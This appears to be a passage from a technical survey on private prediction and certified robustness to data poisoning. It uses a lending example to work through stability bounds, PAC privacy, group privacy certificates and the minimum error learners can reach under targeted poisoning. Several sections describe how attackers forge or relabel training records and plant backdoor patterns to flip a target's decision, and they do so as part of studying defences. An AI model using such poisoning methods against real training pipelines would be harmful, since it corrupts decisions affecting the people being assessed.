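To bound the training error in the agnostic setting, Dwork and Feldman group the steps by level. The walk cannot go up from v to v + 1 twice without coming down in between, so repayments and defaults alternate at each level. On each pair of one repayment and one default, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 1. Any threshold that treats both borrowers alike makes exactly one mistake on them. The learner can do worse than the best threshold only on a few unpaired steps at each of the 2c levels, which add at most 3c mistakes in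 total. When v is at a limit because of the latest record, the learner misclassifies that record with probability at most e^(−εc/2). The training error is therefore at most

the best threshold's training error + 3c/n + e^(−εc/2).

If c = ⌈2 ln(2/α)/ε⌉ and n is large enough, the last two terms sum to at most α. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, c is 74 and 8,854 records are enough.

The approval probability can rise and fall many times as income increases, so this learner needs the multiplicative bound for private predictions. That bound limits the expected error on new applicants to e^ε times the sum of the best threshold's error and α. If the best threshold misclassifies about 8% of applicants, the bound is 14.4%. Keeping the excess error to at most α in general requires ε of order α, so the learner needs about 1/α² records in total.

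These figures do not depend on the number of possible incomes, but the data needed to publish a private model does. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) summarises how. With N possible incomes, the number of records must grow like log N under ε-privacy and like log* N under (ε, δ)-privacy, where log* N is the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to get down to 1. log* N is only 5 for N = 2⁶⁴, but it has no upper limit, so no amount of data is enough for a private model if incomes can be any real number. Private prediction still needs only about 1/(εα) records in the realizable setting.

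### The agnostic setting

Finding the right sample complexity in the agnostic setting took seven years for classes more general than thresholds. Dwork and Feldman began by averaging the outputs of r models, adding Laplace noise to the average and approving with the resulting probability. The average has stability rate 1/r, so the noise has scale 1/(rε), and r must be about 1/(εα) to keep the added error below α. Each model needs d/α² records, so the r models need about d/(εα³) in total.

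Dagan and Feldman improved this in 2020 by flipping labels predicted by their stable learner. That learner needs about d/(γα) + d/α² records, and setting γ = εα gives d/(εα²). Their second method uses the exponential mechanism to choose a classifier h from a list built on a random subset of the records. It then replaces all the recorded outcomes with h's labels and applies the soft majority vote to the relabelled data, which are realizable because h makes no mistakes on them. This method needs d²/(εα) + d/α² records, which is fewer than d/(εα²) only when d is below about 1/α.

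In October 2025 Li and colleagues removed the extra factor of d. Their learner works as follows:

1. Draw a random subset T containing a fraction ε of the records, and call the rest W.
2. List one classifier for every labelling that the class can give to T.
3. Choose a classifier h from the list by the exponential mechanism, and relabel T with it.
4. Run the soft majority vote on the relabelled T, with its privacy parameter set to 1.

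A replaced record falls in T with probability ε, so a privacy parameter of 1 on T gives a parameter of order ε on the full dataset. The classifiers in step 3 are hard to score. Counting their mistakes on T alone is private, but T must then contain d/α² records, and the full dataset 1/ε times as many. Counting their mistakes on all the records breaks the privacy proof. Replacing one record in T changes the list of classifiers, and a classifier on the old list and its closest counterpart on the new one can agree on the rest of T but disagree on every record in W.

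Li and colleagues instead give h the score

min over f in the class of [share of T on which h and f disagree + error of f on W].

This estimates h's error using another classifier, f, that labels T in nearly the same way as h does. Two classifiers that agree on all but one record of T have scores at most about 1/|T| apart, however much they disagree on W. T therefore needs only about d/α records, and the d/α² records needed to estimate errors come from W.

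The proof of accuracy cannot use results on how private models generalise, because only single predictions are private. For each part of T, Li and colleagues therefore pick from the class a classifier that fits the relabelled records perfectly, so that VC theory bounds its error.

The table gives the number of records for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Sample complexity | d = 10 | d = 100 |
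|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with Laplace noise (2018) | d/(εα³) | 8,000,000 | 80,000,000 |
| Stable learner with flipped labels (2020) | d/(εα²) | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Relabelling (2020) | d²/(εα) + d/α² | 204,000 | 20,040,000 |
| Relabelling with the new score (2025) | d/(εα) + d/α² | 24,000 | 240,000 |

The sample size in the last row is optimal up to constants and logarithms, since private prediction needs about d/(εα) records even in the realizable setting, and agnostic learning needs d/α² even without privacy. For d = 10 it is 24,000 records, the same number that Dagan and Feldman's learner needs for stability with γ = 0.01. Up to constants and logarithms, ε-private predictions need no more data than predictions with stability rate ε, although they also rule out leaks through rare labels.

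### Answering many queries

Each further answer reveals a little more about the records. If every answer is ε-private, m answers together are mε-private. The advanced composition theorem gives a smaller total when m is large, at the price of a small positive δ:

√(2m ln(1/δ)) · ε + mε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The last factor is tanh(ε/2) again. For 1,000 answers with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the total is 1.57 instead of 10. To keep the total fixed, the lender must reduce ε for each answer in proportion to 1/√m, so a class of VC dimension d needs about d√m records.

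A private prediction service that answers an unlimited number of queries from a fixed training set is subject to the same limits as a private model. Naor and colleagues prove that any such service yields a private learner with the same number of records, and no such learner exists for thresholds over the real numbers. A service that answers queries indefinitely must therefore get information from outside the training set, and theirs gets it from the queries.

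In each round, the service splits its n current records into about n/d parts, trains a model on each, and answers roughly (n/d)² queries by a private majority vote. It then relabels those queries to agree with some classifier in the class and uses them as the next round's training set. The new set is larger than the old one if n exceeds d². If d = 10 and we ignore constants, 1,000 records support 10,000 queries, which support a million in the next round.

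Since queries now influence later answers, the service must protect the people who ask as well as the people in the original records. Naor and colleagues guarantee privacy against anyone who chooses queries adaptively, but accuracy only when the queries come from the same distribution as the training data. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) puts the initial training set at about d²/(αε²) records, or 200,000 for d = 10, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Learning from queries also gives an attacker a new way to poison the data. To avoid this, Naor and colleagues suggest learning from fresh unlabelled examples instead.

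*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) allows an adversary to choose the queries and still reduces the dependence on m from √m to a power of log m. The method again takes a vote among models trained on disjoint parts of the data. The BetweenThresholds algorithm adds noise to the share of models that vote yes and compares it with two noisy cutoffs near 3/8 and 5/8. The service can answer any number of queries whose share falls outside this range with almost no extra privacy loss, so the loss depends on the number of hard queries, whose share falls inside it.

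Yan limits the number of hard queries by shrinking the class. The service answers a hard query with a random label and from then on considers only classifiers that agree with that answer. If the adversary fixes all m queries in advance, classifiers in the class can label them in at most about m^d ways. Each random answer eliminates at least half of the remaining labellings with probability at least 1/2. After about d log m hard queries, only one labelling is left, so no later query is hard.

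A wrong guess can eliminate the best classifier, so errors build up with the number of hard queries, h = d log m. To compensate, each part must estimate errors h times more precisely, which takes about dh² records. The number of parts is about √h · log m, because the privacy loss from h hard queries grows like √h. Multiplying the records per part by the number of parts gives d^3.5 · log^3.5 m records in total.

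For linear classifiers on d features, Yan's method also works when an adversary chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Every hard query confines the remaining classifiers to a hyperplane in the space of weights, so there can be at most d + 1 hard queries. The method needs d^5.5 · log m records in total.

The high powers of d make these results theoretical for now. With d = 10, natural logarithms and all constants equal to 1, the first bound drops below d√m only after about 10¹⁶ queries, and the second after nearly 10¹². Yan asks whether a single factor of d would be enough when the queries are fixed in advance, and whether classes other than linear classifiers allow a similar result against adaptive adversaries.

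### PAC privacy

Neural networks have no useful proven stability rate in general, so a lender cannot add noise in proportion to γ. Zhu and colleagues replace differential privacy with PAC privacy, which Xiao and Devadas introduced in 2023. PAC privacy sets the noise according to how much the predictions actually vary.

The service draws 128 subsets of a pool of records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. One subset, chosen at random, is the secret, and its model answers all the queries. For each query, the service collects the labels from all 128 models and measures how much they vary. It represents the secret model's label as a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, adds Gaussian noise to the entries for classes on which the models disagree, and releases the class with the largest entry. If all the models agree, it adds no noise.

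The noise keeps the mutual information between the secret and each answer below a budget b. Mutual information measures how much an answer reveals about the secret on average. An attacker who has seen some answers no longer considers all the subsets equally likely, so the service updates the probability of each subset after every answer and uses these probabilities to set the next noise level. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with this adjustment, m answers reveal at most B = mb in total, even to someone who chooses queries adaptively. An earlier method for a fixed secret either let the total grow like m² or needed noise set for the worst case.

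The success rate s of any membership guess then satisfies

s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s)) ≤ B,

which for small B means that s is at most about 1/2 + √(B/2). For b = 2⁻³² and a million queries, B is 0.00023 and the limit is 51.08%. About 477 million queries are possible before the limit reaches 73.11%, the figure for differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on six standard test problems.

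| Dataset | Model trained on the whole pool | Secret model without noise | Private answers, b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 87.39 | 87.17 | 85.84 |
| Bank Marketing | 91.98 | 91.69 | 90.29 |
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 97.37 | 95.80 | 87.79 |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 84.02 | 77.79 | 56.11 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 87.10 | 85.13 | 69.10 |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.61 | 90.44 | 79.25 |

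Reducing b from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³² hardly changes these figures. At 2⁻¹⁶ the noise already makes the answer close to a random choice among the classes on which the models disagree, and unanimous answers stay exact at any budget. The noise therefore reduces accuracy least on the two tabular datasets, where models trained on different subsets give nearly the same predictions. Zhu and colleagues also tested a differentially private vote among models trained on disjoint parts, with the same limit on membership guesses. Its accuracy fell to that of random guessing as the number of queries grew.

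They then attacked their own CIFAR-10 service with the best possible rule for guessing membership from a given set of answers. After a million random queries from the pool, the rule was right 49.85% of the time at b = 2⁻³² and 64.86% at b = 2⁻¹⁶. At b = 2⁻¹², it identified every member after 600,000 queries. An attacker who chose queries more cleverly might do better, but could not exceed the proven limit.

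A lender can also use private answers to train a model that it can publish. Zhu and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 service label 210,000 images from another collection, kept the 40% of labels that passed a statistical test for errors caused by the noise, and trained a new network on them. The network reached 91.86% accuracy, higher than that of the private answers, with the accuracy of membership guesses limited to 50.49%.

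The two kinds of privacy differ even when their membership limits match. Differential privacy compares every pair of neighbouring datasets and holds even if the attacker knows all the other records. PAC privacy relies on the attacker's uncertainty about which subset is the secret one, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker learns about it only through the answers. Their attacker knows the 128 candidate subsets, so learning whether a particular person's record is in the secret subset would rule out half of them. About ten such facts would usually identify the secret subset, which would reveal whether everyone else in the pool is in it.

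PAC privacy also does not imply a low stability rate, because its guarantee applies to one fixed pool. Suppose all 128 models refuse an applicant, so the service always refuses. An attacker who replaces one record in the pool changes 64 of the 128 training subsets. If the new record reverses the decisions of all 64 models trained on those subsets, the probability of approval rises from 0 to 1/2.

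## How stability limits the effect of poisoned examples

An attacker with a poisoning budget of k can turn the true training set S into any dataset S′ that differs from it in at most k records. We can get from S to S′ by replacing one record at a time. If the learner has stability rate γ, each replacement moves the distribution of its prediction at x by at most γ. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two ends of this path is at most the sum of the steps, so

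TV(A(S, x), A(S′, x)) ≤ kγ.

With γ = 0.01, five forged records can change an applicant's approval probability by at most 0.05. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the target in advance, because γ is a worst case over all records and applicants.

Vijitbenjaronk's (2020) master's thesis at the University of Illinois, *Provable stability defenses for targeted data poisoning*, was an early work to use stability in this way. It proposed algorithmic stability as a sufficient condition for resisting targeted attacks and derived upper bounds on what such attacks can achieve against a stable algorithm. Its subjects include uniform stability and a stable support vector machine. The thesis also proposed a learner that resists popular attacks. Experiments on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and filtering spam agreed with the theory.

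### Sampled labels and majority labels

A lender can turn the prediction distribution into a decision by drawing one label from it (the sampled label) or by taking the most probable label (the majority label). Stability limits the effect of poisoned examples on both labels, but in different ways.

For the sampled label, no dataset within the budget can raise the probability of a mistake by more than kγ. Averaging over applicants gives

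error under the worst targeted attack ≤ clean error + kγ.

If the clean error is 8%, γ = 0.01 and k = 5, the error under attack is at most 13%, even if every applicant has a separate attacker who forges a different five records.

This bound assumes that the attacker chooses the records without knowing the learner's random numbers. Chornomaz and colleagues show that their shared random number u makes this assumption unnecessary. An attacker who knows u can reverse the decision only if u lies within kγ of the clean approval probability. Since u does not depend on the records or the applicant, this adds at most kγ to the average error, as before. Some applicants who know u will be sure of success, but the bound already accounts for them.

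For the majority label, let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest label probabilities at x. The attack can lower p₁ by at most kγ and raise any other label's probability by at most kγ. The majority label therefore cannot change if

p₁ − p₂ > 2kγ.

With two labels, this means p₁ must exceed 1/2 + kγ. The largest k that satisfies the condition is a certificate for this applicant, which proves that replacing up to k training examples cannot change the decision.

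Because the majority label is deterministic, its guarantee holds only for applicants whose approval probability is far enough from 0.5. Suppose γ = 0.01 and an applicant's approval probability is 0.52. Three forged records could lower it to 0.49, which would change the majority label from approval to refusal but reduce the chance that the sampled label is an approval by only 0.03. If the approval probability is 0.90, 39 forged records cannot change the majority label, but they could lower the chance that the sampled label is an approval to 0.51.

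We can also compare the two by their average error. If the majority label is wrong after the attack, the learner's probability of a mistake must have been at least 1/2 − kγ before it. By Markov's inequality, this is true of at most a share

L_D/(1/2 − kγ)

of applicants, where L_D is the clean error of the sampled label. With L_D = 1% and kγ = 0.2, the bound is 3.3% for the majority label and 21% for the sampled label. With L_D = 20%, it is 67% for the majority label and 40% for the sampled label. An accurate learner thus gains from taking the majority, and an inaccurate one may lose.

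The lender never sees the clean dataset, but it can check the gap on the records it holds because the kγ bound is the same from the clean dataset to the poisoned one as in reverse. If the gap exceeds 2kγ, every dataset within k replacements of the lender's records gives the same majority label. These include the clean dataset if the attacker replaced at most k records.

### An example with 50,000 records

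Suppose the lender has n = 50,000 records and trains each model on a random subset of 500. The rate is γ = 500/50,000 = 0.01. If the learner approves an applicant with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1, the gap is 0.8. The condition 2kγ < 0.8 holds for k up to 39.

This certificate is lower than it needs to be. The attack has no effect on a run whose subset contains none of the k forged records. The sum kγ overestimates the chance of drawing a forged record, because it counts a subset with two forged records twice. The exact chance of drawing at least one is

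1 − (1 − 500/n)(1 − 500/(n − 1)) … (1 − 500/(n − k + 1)) ≈ 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

The approval probability can fall by at most this amount.

| Forged records k | kγ | Exact chance of drawing one | Lowest approval probability (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.804 |
| 39 | 0.39 | 0.324 | 0.576 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.395 | 0.505 |
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.401 | 0.499 |

The exact calculation therefore gives a certificate of 50. A higher certificate would require more knowledge of the training procedure, since some procedures might refuse the applicant whenever the subset contains a forged record. If the lender draws the 500 records with replacement, the number of forged records in the subset follows a binomial distribution. The certificate then rises to 51 because repeated draws leave fewer distinct records in the subset.

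Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call it pessimistic to assume that one retained forgery compromises the learner. They do better when the attacker can change each record only slightly. Suppose the attacker can move a borrower's description by a distance of at most c but cannot change outcomes. The lender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every description it draws. If the subset contains s altered records, the noisy subsets are at most

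2Φ(c√s/(2σ)) − 1

apart in total variation distance, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With c = σ, this is 0.38 for one altered record instead of 1. Averaged over the binomial distribution for k = 50, it is 0.16, compared with 0.39 without noise. The noise also makes the models less accurate, so the original probability of 0.9 may not survive it.

In practice, the lender must estimate the approval probability from repeated runs. If 900 of 1,000 models approve, the true probability is above 0.841 with 99.9% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, and the exact certificate drops from 50 to 41.

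Splitting the records into 100 disjoint parts also gives γ = 0.01, but here the linear bound is exact because the attacker can place each forged record in a different part. If 90 of the 100 models approve, changing 39 of them leaves 51 approvals, while changing 40 would produce a tie. Gao and colleagues use this margin, the winning votes minus half the number of models, as their certificate.

An attacker may also be able to reorder the records. If the lender assigns records to parts by position, moving the last record to the front can change every part. Gao and colleagues instead assign each record by a random hash of its contents, so its position doesn't matter. A replacement can then affect two parts, the one that loses the old record and the one that gains the new one. In the example, this lowers the certificate from 39 replacements to 19. Reordering doesn't affect a learner that draws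 a random subset, because every record is equally likely to be drawn, whatever its position.

### Group privacy as a bound on poisoning

If single predictions are ε-differentially private, replacing k training records can increase any label's probability by a factor of at most e^(kε). This follows from applying the privacy guarantee once for each replaced record, an extension called group privacy. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy as a defence against poisoning for learners whose whole trained model is private.

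Suppose an ε-private learner with ε = 0.1 approves an applicant with probability 0.9, and k = 10 training examples are replaced. The best stability rate that follows from ε-privacy is tanh(0.05), or about 0.05. The additive bound therefore allows the approval probability to fall by 0.50 to 0.40, so it cannot certify that approval remains the more likely label. The multiplicative bound is more useful when applied to the minority label, refusal. The probability of refusal can grow from 0.1 to at most 0.1 · e = 0.272, so the probability of approval stays above 0.72. Applying the same factor to the majority label would guarantee an approval probability of only 0.9/e = 0.33.

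In general, if the minority label has probability q, the majority cannot change as long as e^(kε)q < 1/2, or

k < ln(1/(2q))/ε.

For q = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this bound covers 16 replacements. For q = 0.001, it covers 62, whereas the additive bound never covers more than ten, however confident the learner is. Knowing the mechanism can increase the number covered. In the soft majority vote of Dwork and Feldman, an approval probability of 0.9 at ε = 0.1 corresponds to a lead of about 44 votes. Each replacement reduces the lead by at most two, so the certificate covers 21 replacements rather than 16.

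With (ε, δ)-privacy, each step also adds δ, and later steps multiply what earlier ones added. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use the resulting bound to certify predictions: k replacements give (kε, δₖ)-privacy with

δₖ = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and k = 10, δₖ is 0.00016, which hardly affects the example. As ε approaches 0, δₖ approaches kδ, so the kγ bound is the group privacy bound with ε = 0 and δ = γ.

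Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, combine the additive and multiplicative bounds in one condition. For each ε, let δ(ε) be the smallest δ for which the predictions before and after any permitted attack satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality. The majority label cannot change if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

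The first maximum is a lower limit on the top label's probability after the attack, and the second is a lower limit on the probability that the runner-up is not chosen. Since δ(0) is the total variation distance, setting ε = 0 in both terms gives the condition p₁ − p₂ > 2δ(0). Here ε may also be negative. If the predictions are ε₀-private, setting ε = −kε₀ gives the bound on the minority label.

A combination of this kind improves the certificate for Dagan and Feldman's stable learner. Flipping outcomes doesn't change the learner's list of candidates and affects only the exponential mechanism, so k flips multiply the probability of the minority label by at most e^(kγ/4). With γ = 0.01 and an approval probability of 0.9, the certificate covers 643 flips. If the attacker replaces whole records, we must add the chance that a replaced record enters the random subset of γn/2 = 250 records that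 determines the list, and the certificate falls to 93 replacements. This is still more than twice the 39 given by the kγ bound.

Ma and colleagues apply group privacy to any non-negative quantity that an attacker wants to reduce, such as the expected distance between the trained weights and weights of the attacker's choice. To reduce it by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records. With ε = 0.1, halving it requires changing at least seven records. They also wrote attacks on learners that add noise either to the training objective or to the trained weights. The attacks worked when they could alter enough records, but they did less damage than the bound permits, so either stronger attacks exist or private learners resist poisoning better than group privacy implies.

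### Estimating the error from a poisoned sample

Stability can also extend the bounds on generalisation error to a poisoned sample, because the learner trained on the poisoned set S′ behaves much like the one trained on the clean set S. Let L_T(S) be the average error on a dataset T of the learner trained on S, and let L_D(S) be its error on new applicants. If S′ differs from S in at most k records, then

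L_D(S′) ≤ L_S′(S′) + [L_D(S) − L_S(S)] + 2kγ + k/n.

The first term is the training error that the lender observes, and the bracket is the generalisation gap on clean data. The proof replaces the poisoned set with the clean one, and then goes back:

1. L_D(S′) ≤ L_D(S) + kγ, because the attack moves every prediction by at most kγ.
2. L_D(S) equals L_S(S) plus the clean gap.
3. L_S(S) ≤ L_S(S′) + kγ, for the same reason as in step 1.
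4. L_S(S′) ≤ L_S′(S′) + k/n, because S and S′ differ in at most k of the n tested records, and each contributes at most 1/n to the average.

Step 1 also holds if each applicant faces a different poisoned dataset, so the right-hand side bounds the error under targeted poisoning as well.

Suppose the lender reduces its subsets to 50 of the 50,000 records, so γ = 0.001, and observes a training error of 8%. With k = 5, the attack adds 2kγ = 1% and k/n = 0.01% to the error bound. The clean gap is at most 0.1% on average, so if 8% is the average training error, the average error is at most about 9.1%. For a single training set, the Chebyshev bound limits the gap to 3.3% with 95% probability, so the error is at most 12.4% with the same probability. Both gap bounds apply despite the attack because they concern the clean set S, whose records were drawn independently from D before the attacker changed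 any of them.

The term 2kγ accounts for an attacker who reads the honest records before forging others. Boudou and colleagues prove a related bound on the average gap between the error on new data and the training error on the honest records alone. This gap is at most the largest change in loss that changing one honest record can cause while the attack is in place. If the attacker chooses the forged records without seeing the honest ones, this change is at most γ for the learner here, and the bound has no 2kγ term. If the attacker reacts to the honest data, changing one honest record can also change which records the attacker forges, so the loss may change by more than γ.

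Keeping some records for testing does not remove the problem, because an attacker who sees them can forge training records that make the learner do well on them in particular. The test error is then no longer an independent check. The four steps above still apply with the test records in place of the training records. The bound again grows by 2kγ for k forged training records, plus 1/1,000 for each forged record in a test set of 1,000.

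### Where the guarantees fail

The bound on the sampled label is vacuous once the number of poisoned examples, k, reaches 1/γ, and certificates based on the linear bound kγ stop at half that number. For γ = 0.01, this linear bound cannot certify any applicant's prediction against more than 49 poisoned examples. For models trained on random subsets, an exact calculation can certify a prediction against at most 68, even if every model agrees. Using smaller subsets lowers γ but leaves less data for each model.

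A limit of this order may be unavoidable. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if accurate predictions need m clean examples, a training set of n can tolerate only about n/m poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. They verify this in several cases. With m = 500 and n = 50,000, n/m is 100, which is also 1/γ for a learner that trains on random subsets of 500. One possible reason for the limit is that some types of applicant are rare. If a type appears once in 500 records, a learner needs about 500 records to see one example. The full dataset contains about 100 such examples, so an attacker who can forge 100 records can relabel all of them.

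More data helps against a fixed number of forged records, but not necessarily against a fixed fraction η. With random subsets of m records, γ = m/n and k = ηn, so

kγ = ηm.

If the subset size and the fraction of forged records are fixed, the size of the full dataset barely affects the chance that a subset contains a forged record. With 0.1% of the records forged, a subset of 500 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one, whether the lender has 50,000 records or five million. If the lender instead keeps γ at 0.01 and lets the subset grow, five million records give subsets of 50,000, each with about 50 forged records.

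Gao and colleagues handle a budget k that grows more slowly than n by using subsets of √(n/k) records. The chance of drawing a forged record is then at most √(k/n). With n = 50,000 and k = 5, the subset has 100 records and the chance is at most 1%. As k/n falls, the subset grows and this bound shrinks. If k stays at 0.1% of n, however, the subset stays at 32 records and the bound at 3.2%, so neither accuracy nor safety improves as n grows.

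For linear classifiers, they also show that any learner whose clean error is far below the poisoned fraction can be made to fail on almost every target. The attacker flips labels near the target so that the poisoned records look like clean data labelled by another linear rule. A learner accurate enough to learn that rule from clean data will follow it. The lowest possible error for a given η is a separate question from how well stability bounds the error.

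A stable prediction can also be wrong. A lender that refuses everyone has γ = 0, so its decisions are certified against any number of replacements, even for applicants who would have repaid. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, therefore separate the stability of a prediction from its ordinary error, and note that their certificates cover predictions that may be false. Gao and colleagues define a more informative measure, the share of applicants whose decision is both correct and certified for at least k replacements. If 92% of decisions are correct but only 70% are also certified for k = 10, only those 70% are guaranteed to stay correct when an attacker can replace up to 10 training examples.

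All these bounds compare two training sets at the same test point, so they don't cover changes to the test input. For example, an applicant may overstate their income. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the test input. If the input changes from x to x′, the approval probability can change by up to kγ plus the difference between p_S(x) and p_S(x′), and γ does not limit that difference.

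The lender can limit it by adding noise to the application before making a prediction. Suppose the noise keeps the distributions of the noisy inputs for x and x′ within τ of each other in total variation distance. For a learner that picks one of r models trained on disjoint parts, Saxena and colleagues show that the joint attack moves the prediction by at most

kγ + (1 − kγ)τ, with γ = 1/r.

The first term is the chance of picking a poisoned model, and the second accounts for the effect of the altered input when the model is clean. With 100 parts, 20 forged records and τ = 0.1, the total is 0.28. If the learner approved the original application with probability 0.9 under this noise, it still approves with probability at least 0.62 after both changes.

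## The lowest error achievable under targeted poisoning

The bounds so far limit the damage an attacker can do to a learner with a known stability rate. A lender that has not yet chosen a learner may want to know the lowest error that any learner, stable or not, can achieve under attack. This error depends on the poisoned fraction η, the VC dimension d, and whether some classifier in the class is always right.

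We can set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses the distribution D of applicants and outcomes.
2. Chance supplies a clean training set S of n records and a test example (x, y), all independent draws from D.
3. The attacker sees S, x and y, and replaces up to ηn records. The result is S′.
4. The learner trains on S′ and predicts a label for x.
5. The attacker wins if this label differs from y.

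The error under attack is the attacker's chance of winning. In the agnostic setting we subtract OPT, the clean error of the best classifier in the class, to get the excess error. Since the attacker chooses the population D, a guarantee must hold for every D. The results assume n ≥ 1/η, because with fewer records the attacker cannot replace even one.

### A vanishing fraction of forged records

In 2021 Gao and colleagues proved that, in the realizable setting, every PAC learnable class stays learnable under attack if η = k/n goes to zero as n grows. Their random-subset learner achieves this against attackers who do not know its random numbers. For attackers who do know them, a second learner splits all the records into about √(kn) parts, each the size of one of those subsets, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. The attacker can then spoil at most a fraction √(k/n) of the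 models.

If η stays constant, high accuracy on clean data can make a learner vulnerable. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the applicants' descriptions lie on two circles in three dimensions, one above the other. Everyone on the upper circle repays and everyone on the lower circle defaults. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane that gives the target the wrong label now fits the poisoned records perfectly. If a learner always returns a linear classifier, and its error on clean data is at most η/4 with probability 99%, then with enough records the attack succeeds about 99% of the time.

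To withstand a constant η, a learner must therefore give up some accuracy on clean data. The best learners do this by limiting how much they rely on any small group of records, and they need the value of η in advance.

### The realizable setting

Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that the lowest achievable error in the realizable setting is of order dη. Their learner is deterministic. It splits the records into about 7ηn parts of about 1/(7η) records each, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. The proof has three steps:

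1. Each model comes from an algorithm called the one-inclusion graph, whose expected error on m clean records is at most d/(m + 1). Here this is at most 7dη.
2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the models are wrong about a random applicant is at most 6 · 7dη = 42dη.
3. The attacker can change at most ηn parts, which is no more than another sixth. For all other applicants, fewer than a third of the models are wrong after the attack, so the majority is right.

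The error under attack is therefore at most 42dη. With d = 10 and 5 forged records out of 50,000, the learner trains 35 models on about 1,430 records each, and the bound is 4.2%. More data does not reduce the bound if η stays the same, because the learner then trains more models of the same quality.

The lower bound again uses rare types of applicant. The class shatters d descriptions, of which d − 1 are rare, each making up a share η/2 of applicants. A fair coin decides whether each rare type repays. A rare type has ηn/2 records on average, so at least half of the time it has no more than ηn, the attacker's budget. The attacker can then relabel all of them as defaults, leaving the learner to guess because the data no longer contain any information about whether this type repays. The target belongs to a rare type with probability η(d − 1)/2. The budget is sufficient at least half of the time,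 and the guess is then wrong half of the time, so the error is at least η(d − 1)/8. Hanneke and colleagues state a bound half as large. The argument also covers randomised learners, so in the realizable setting randomness can reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

The exact value of that constant is unknown, and in the example the lower bound is about 0.01% while the upper bound is 4.2%. A lender may also have to use a single simple rule, such as one linear classifier, and a majority vote of linear classifiers is generally not linear. Hanneke and colleagues give a version that returns one linear classifier, but its bound is 20d³η, which exceeds 1 in the example. They do not know whether the factor d³ is necessary.

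### Why deterministic learners fail in the agnostic setting

If all applicants share one description, the clean labels all agree in the realizable setting, so the majority label is right as long as the attacker forges fewer than half of the records. But if each applicant repays with some probability q, predicting an outcome is like predicting a coin toss. Hanneke and colleagues use this case to show that every deterministic learner fails.

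Let F(q) be the probability that the learner approves after training on a clean dataset with repayment rate q. F(0) must be 0 and F(1) must be 1, since otherwise the learner is always wrong when everyone defaults or when everyone repays. F is a polynomial in q and therefore continuous, so F(q) = 1/2 for some q, which the attacker chooses as the repayment rate.

Half of all datasets now lead to approval and half to refusal. An inequality that Talagrand proved in 1995 implies that almost every dataset differs in only a small fraction of its records from one that leads to the opposite decision. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the attacker can obtain whichever decision is wrong by changing at most √(n ln(2n)) records. This is 759 records, or 1.5%, for n = 50,000, and about 9,000, or 0.18%, for n = 5 million, so a given poisoned fraction does more damage as the dataset grows. The learner is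 wrong almost every time, whereas always predicting the more common outcome would be wrong at most half the time.

A simple majority vote shows the weakness at its critical repayment rate, 1/2. At that rate, the number of repaid loans among 50,000 records has a mean of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 112, so altering a few hundred records is nearly always enough to change the result.

Deterministic learners are still useful when the best classifier makes few mistakes. With a different algorithm for the individual models, Hanneke and colleagues' majority vote has error at most C · OPT plus a term of order dη, for some constant C. This bound is uninformative in the coin example, where OPT can be close to 1/2. In their theorem on the limits of deterministic learners, they state only that the error can be at least 2 · OPT, but their proof gives the much stronger result above.

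### The exponential-weights learner

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomised learners could do better. In 2025 Chornomaz and colleagues proved that they can, and that the lowest excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

For a single type of applicant, it is enough for the lender to draw about 1/η records at random and follow the majority among them. With η = 0.0001, the lender draws 10,000 records from a much larger dataset, and on average one of them is forged. The bound kγ equals this average, 1, so it gives no information. But one record rarely changes the majority among 10,000. Even at q = 1/2, where the vote is closest, the number of repaid loans in the subset has a standard deviation of 50, and shifting it by one changes the probability of approval by only about 0.8%. The random draw also reduces accuracy somewhat, again by an amount of order √η.

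This argument does not extend to richer classes, because a general learner might change its output completely when one record in its subset changes. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore use the exponential mechanism from Dagan and Feldman's stable learner. They write the weight of a classifier h on a finite list H as exp(−t · L_S(h)), where L_S(h) is its training error, so t corresponds to εn/2. This parameter balances two costs:

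- The expected training error exceeds that of the best classifier on the list by at most ln|H|/t. A larger t makes the learner more accurate.
- Replacing a fraction η of the records changes each L_S(h) by at most η, and therefore each classifier's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). Chornomaz and colleagues bound the resulting change in the prediction by 4tη. A smaller t makes the learner more stable.

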